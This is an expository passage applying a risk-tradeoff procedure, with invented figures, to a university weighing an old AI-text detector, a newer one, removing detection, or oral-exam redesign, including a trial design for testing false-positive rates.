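Graham and Wiener's work on risk tradeoffs suggests comparing the alternatives before adding another safeguard. Combined with the problems that other AI safeguards have had, it leads to this procedure:

1. Compare four options: doing nothing new, adding the next fix, removing the safeguard and redesigning the activity.
2. For each option, name the people who bear each harm.
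3. Measure the side effects in a trial, because a reproduction ratio estimated from a few good results can be badly wrong.
4. Before the trial begins, set a date or an error rate at which the safeguard ends. Otherwise it may continue simply because nobody has decided to stop it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a university's detector contract is about to expire and a seller offers a newer detector. The university's 2,500 students write 10,000 essays a term. AI writes 1,200 of the essays, and half of those go through a humanizer. The old detector catches 80% of ordinary AI text and 4% of humanized text, and it wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays. The new one also catches 80% of ordinary AI text, but it catches 30% of humanized text and wrongly flags only 0.1% of human-written essays. Staff spend an hour on each flag. The university could instead redesign its assessment by letting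 students use AI in their essays and giving each student a 20-minute oral exam every term.

| Option | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Staff hours | Who bears the main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old detector | 504 | 88 | 592 | Students falsely flagged, and honest students competing with 696 unflagged AI essays |
| Buy the new detector | 660 | 9 | 669 | A few students falsely flagged, and honest students competing with 540 unflagged AI essays |
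| Remove the detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest students competing with at least 1,200 AI essays |
| Redesign | Not applicable | Not applicable | 833 | Staff, and students for whom oral exams are harder |

Removal alone saves the most time and prevents the false flags, but cheating would probably rise once students knew nobody was checking. The new detector wrongly flags far fewer honest students than the old one, so it is better even if humanizers soon reduce its advantage. The redesign doesn't depend on keeping up with humanizers, but it takes about a quarter more staff time than the new detector. It also shifts harm to disabled students and others who had gained little from cheating, and one short exam can't cover everything in four essays.

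The university could try both before deciding. To check the new detector, the university could run it on essays that 3,000 different students wrote before ChatGPT, with the names removed. The promised false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about three flags. If the university rejects the detector at eight or more flags, it has about a 1% chance of rejecting one that meets the promised rate and about a 98% chance of rejecting one with a rate of 0.5%. It should also count errors separately for groups such as second-language and autistic students. A group of 100 essays would give only a rough estimate, because the true rate could be about 3% even if the detector flagged none of them.

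Meanwhile, one department could run the oral exams for a term and record the staff hours, the requests for adjustments, and whether any group's marks fell below those for its earlier supervised work.

If the detector passes, the university could buy it for one year and use it only to start conversations about essays that still count and have no supervised check. The contract would end between terms, on a date teachers knew in advance, and the university would renew it only if most of those conversations turned up other evidence of AI use. If the detector fails, the university would let the old contract expire too, and give unsupervised essays less weight until the oral exams were ready.
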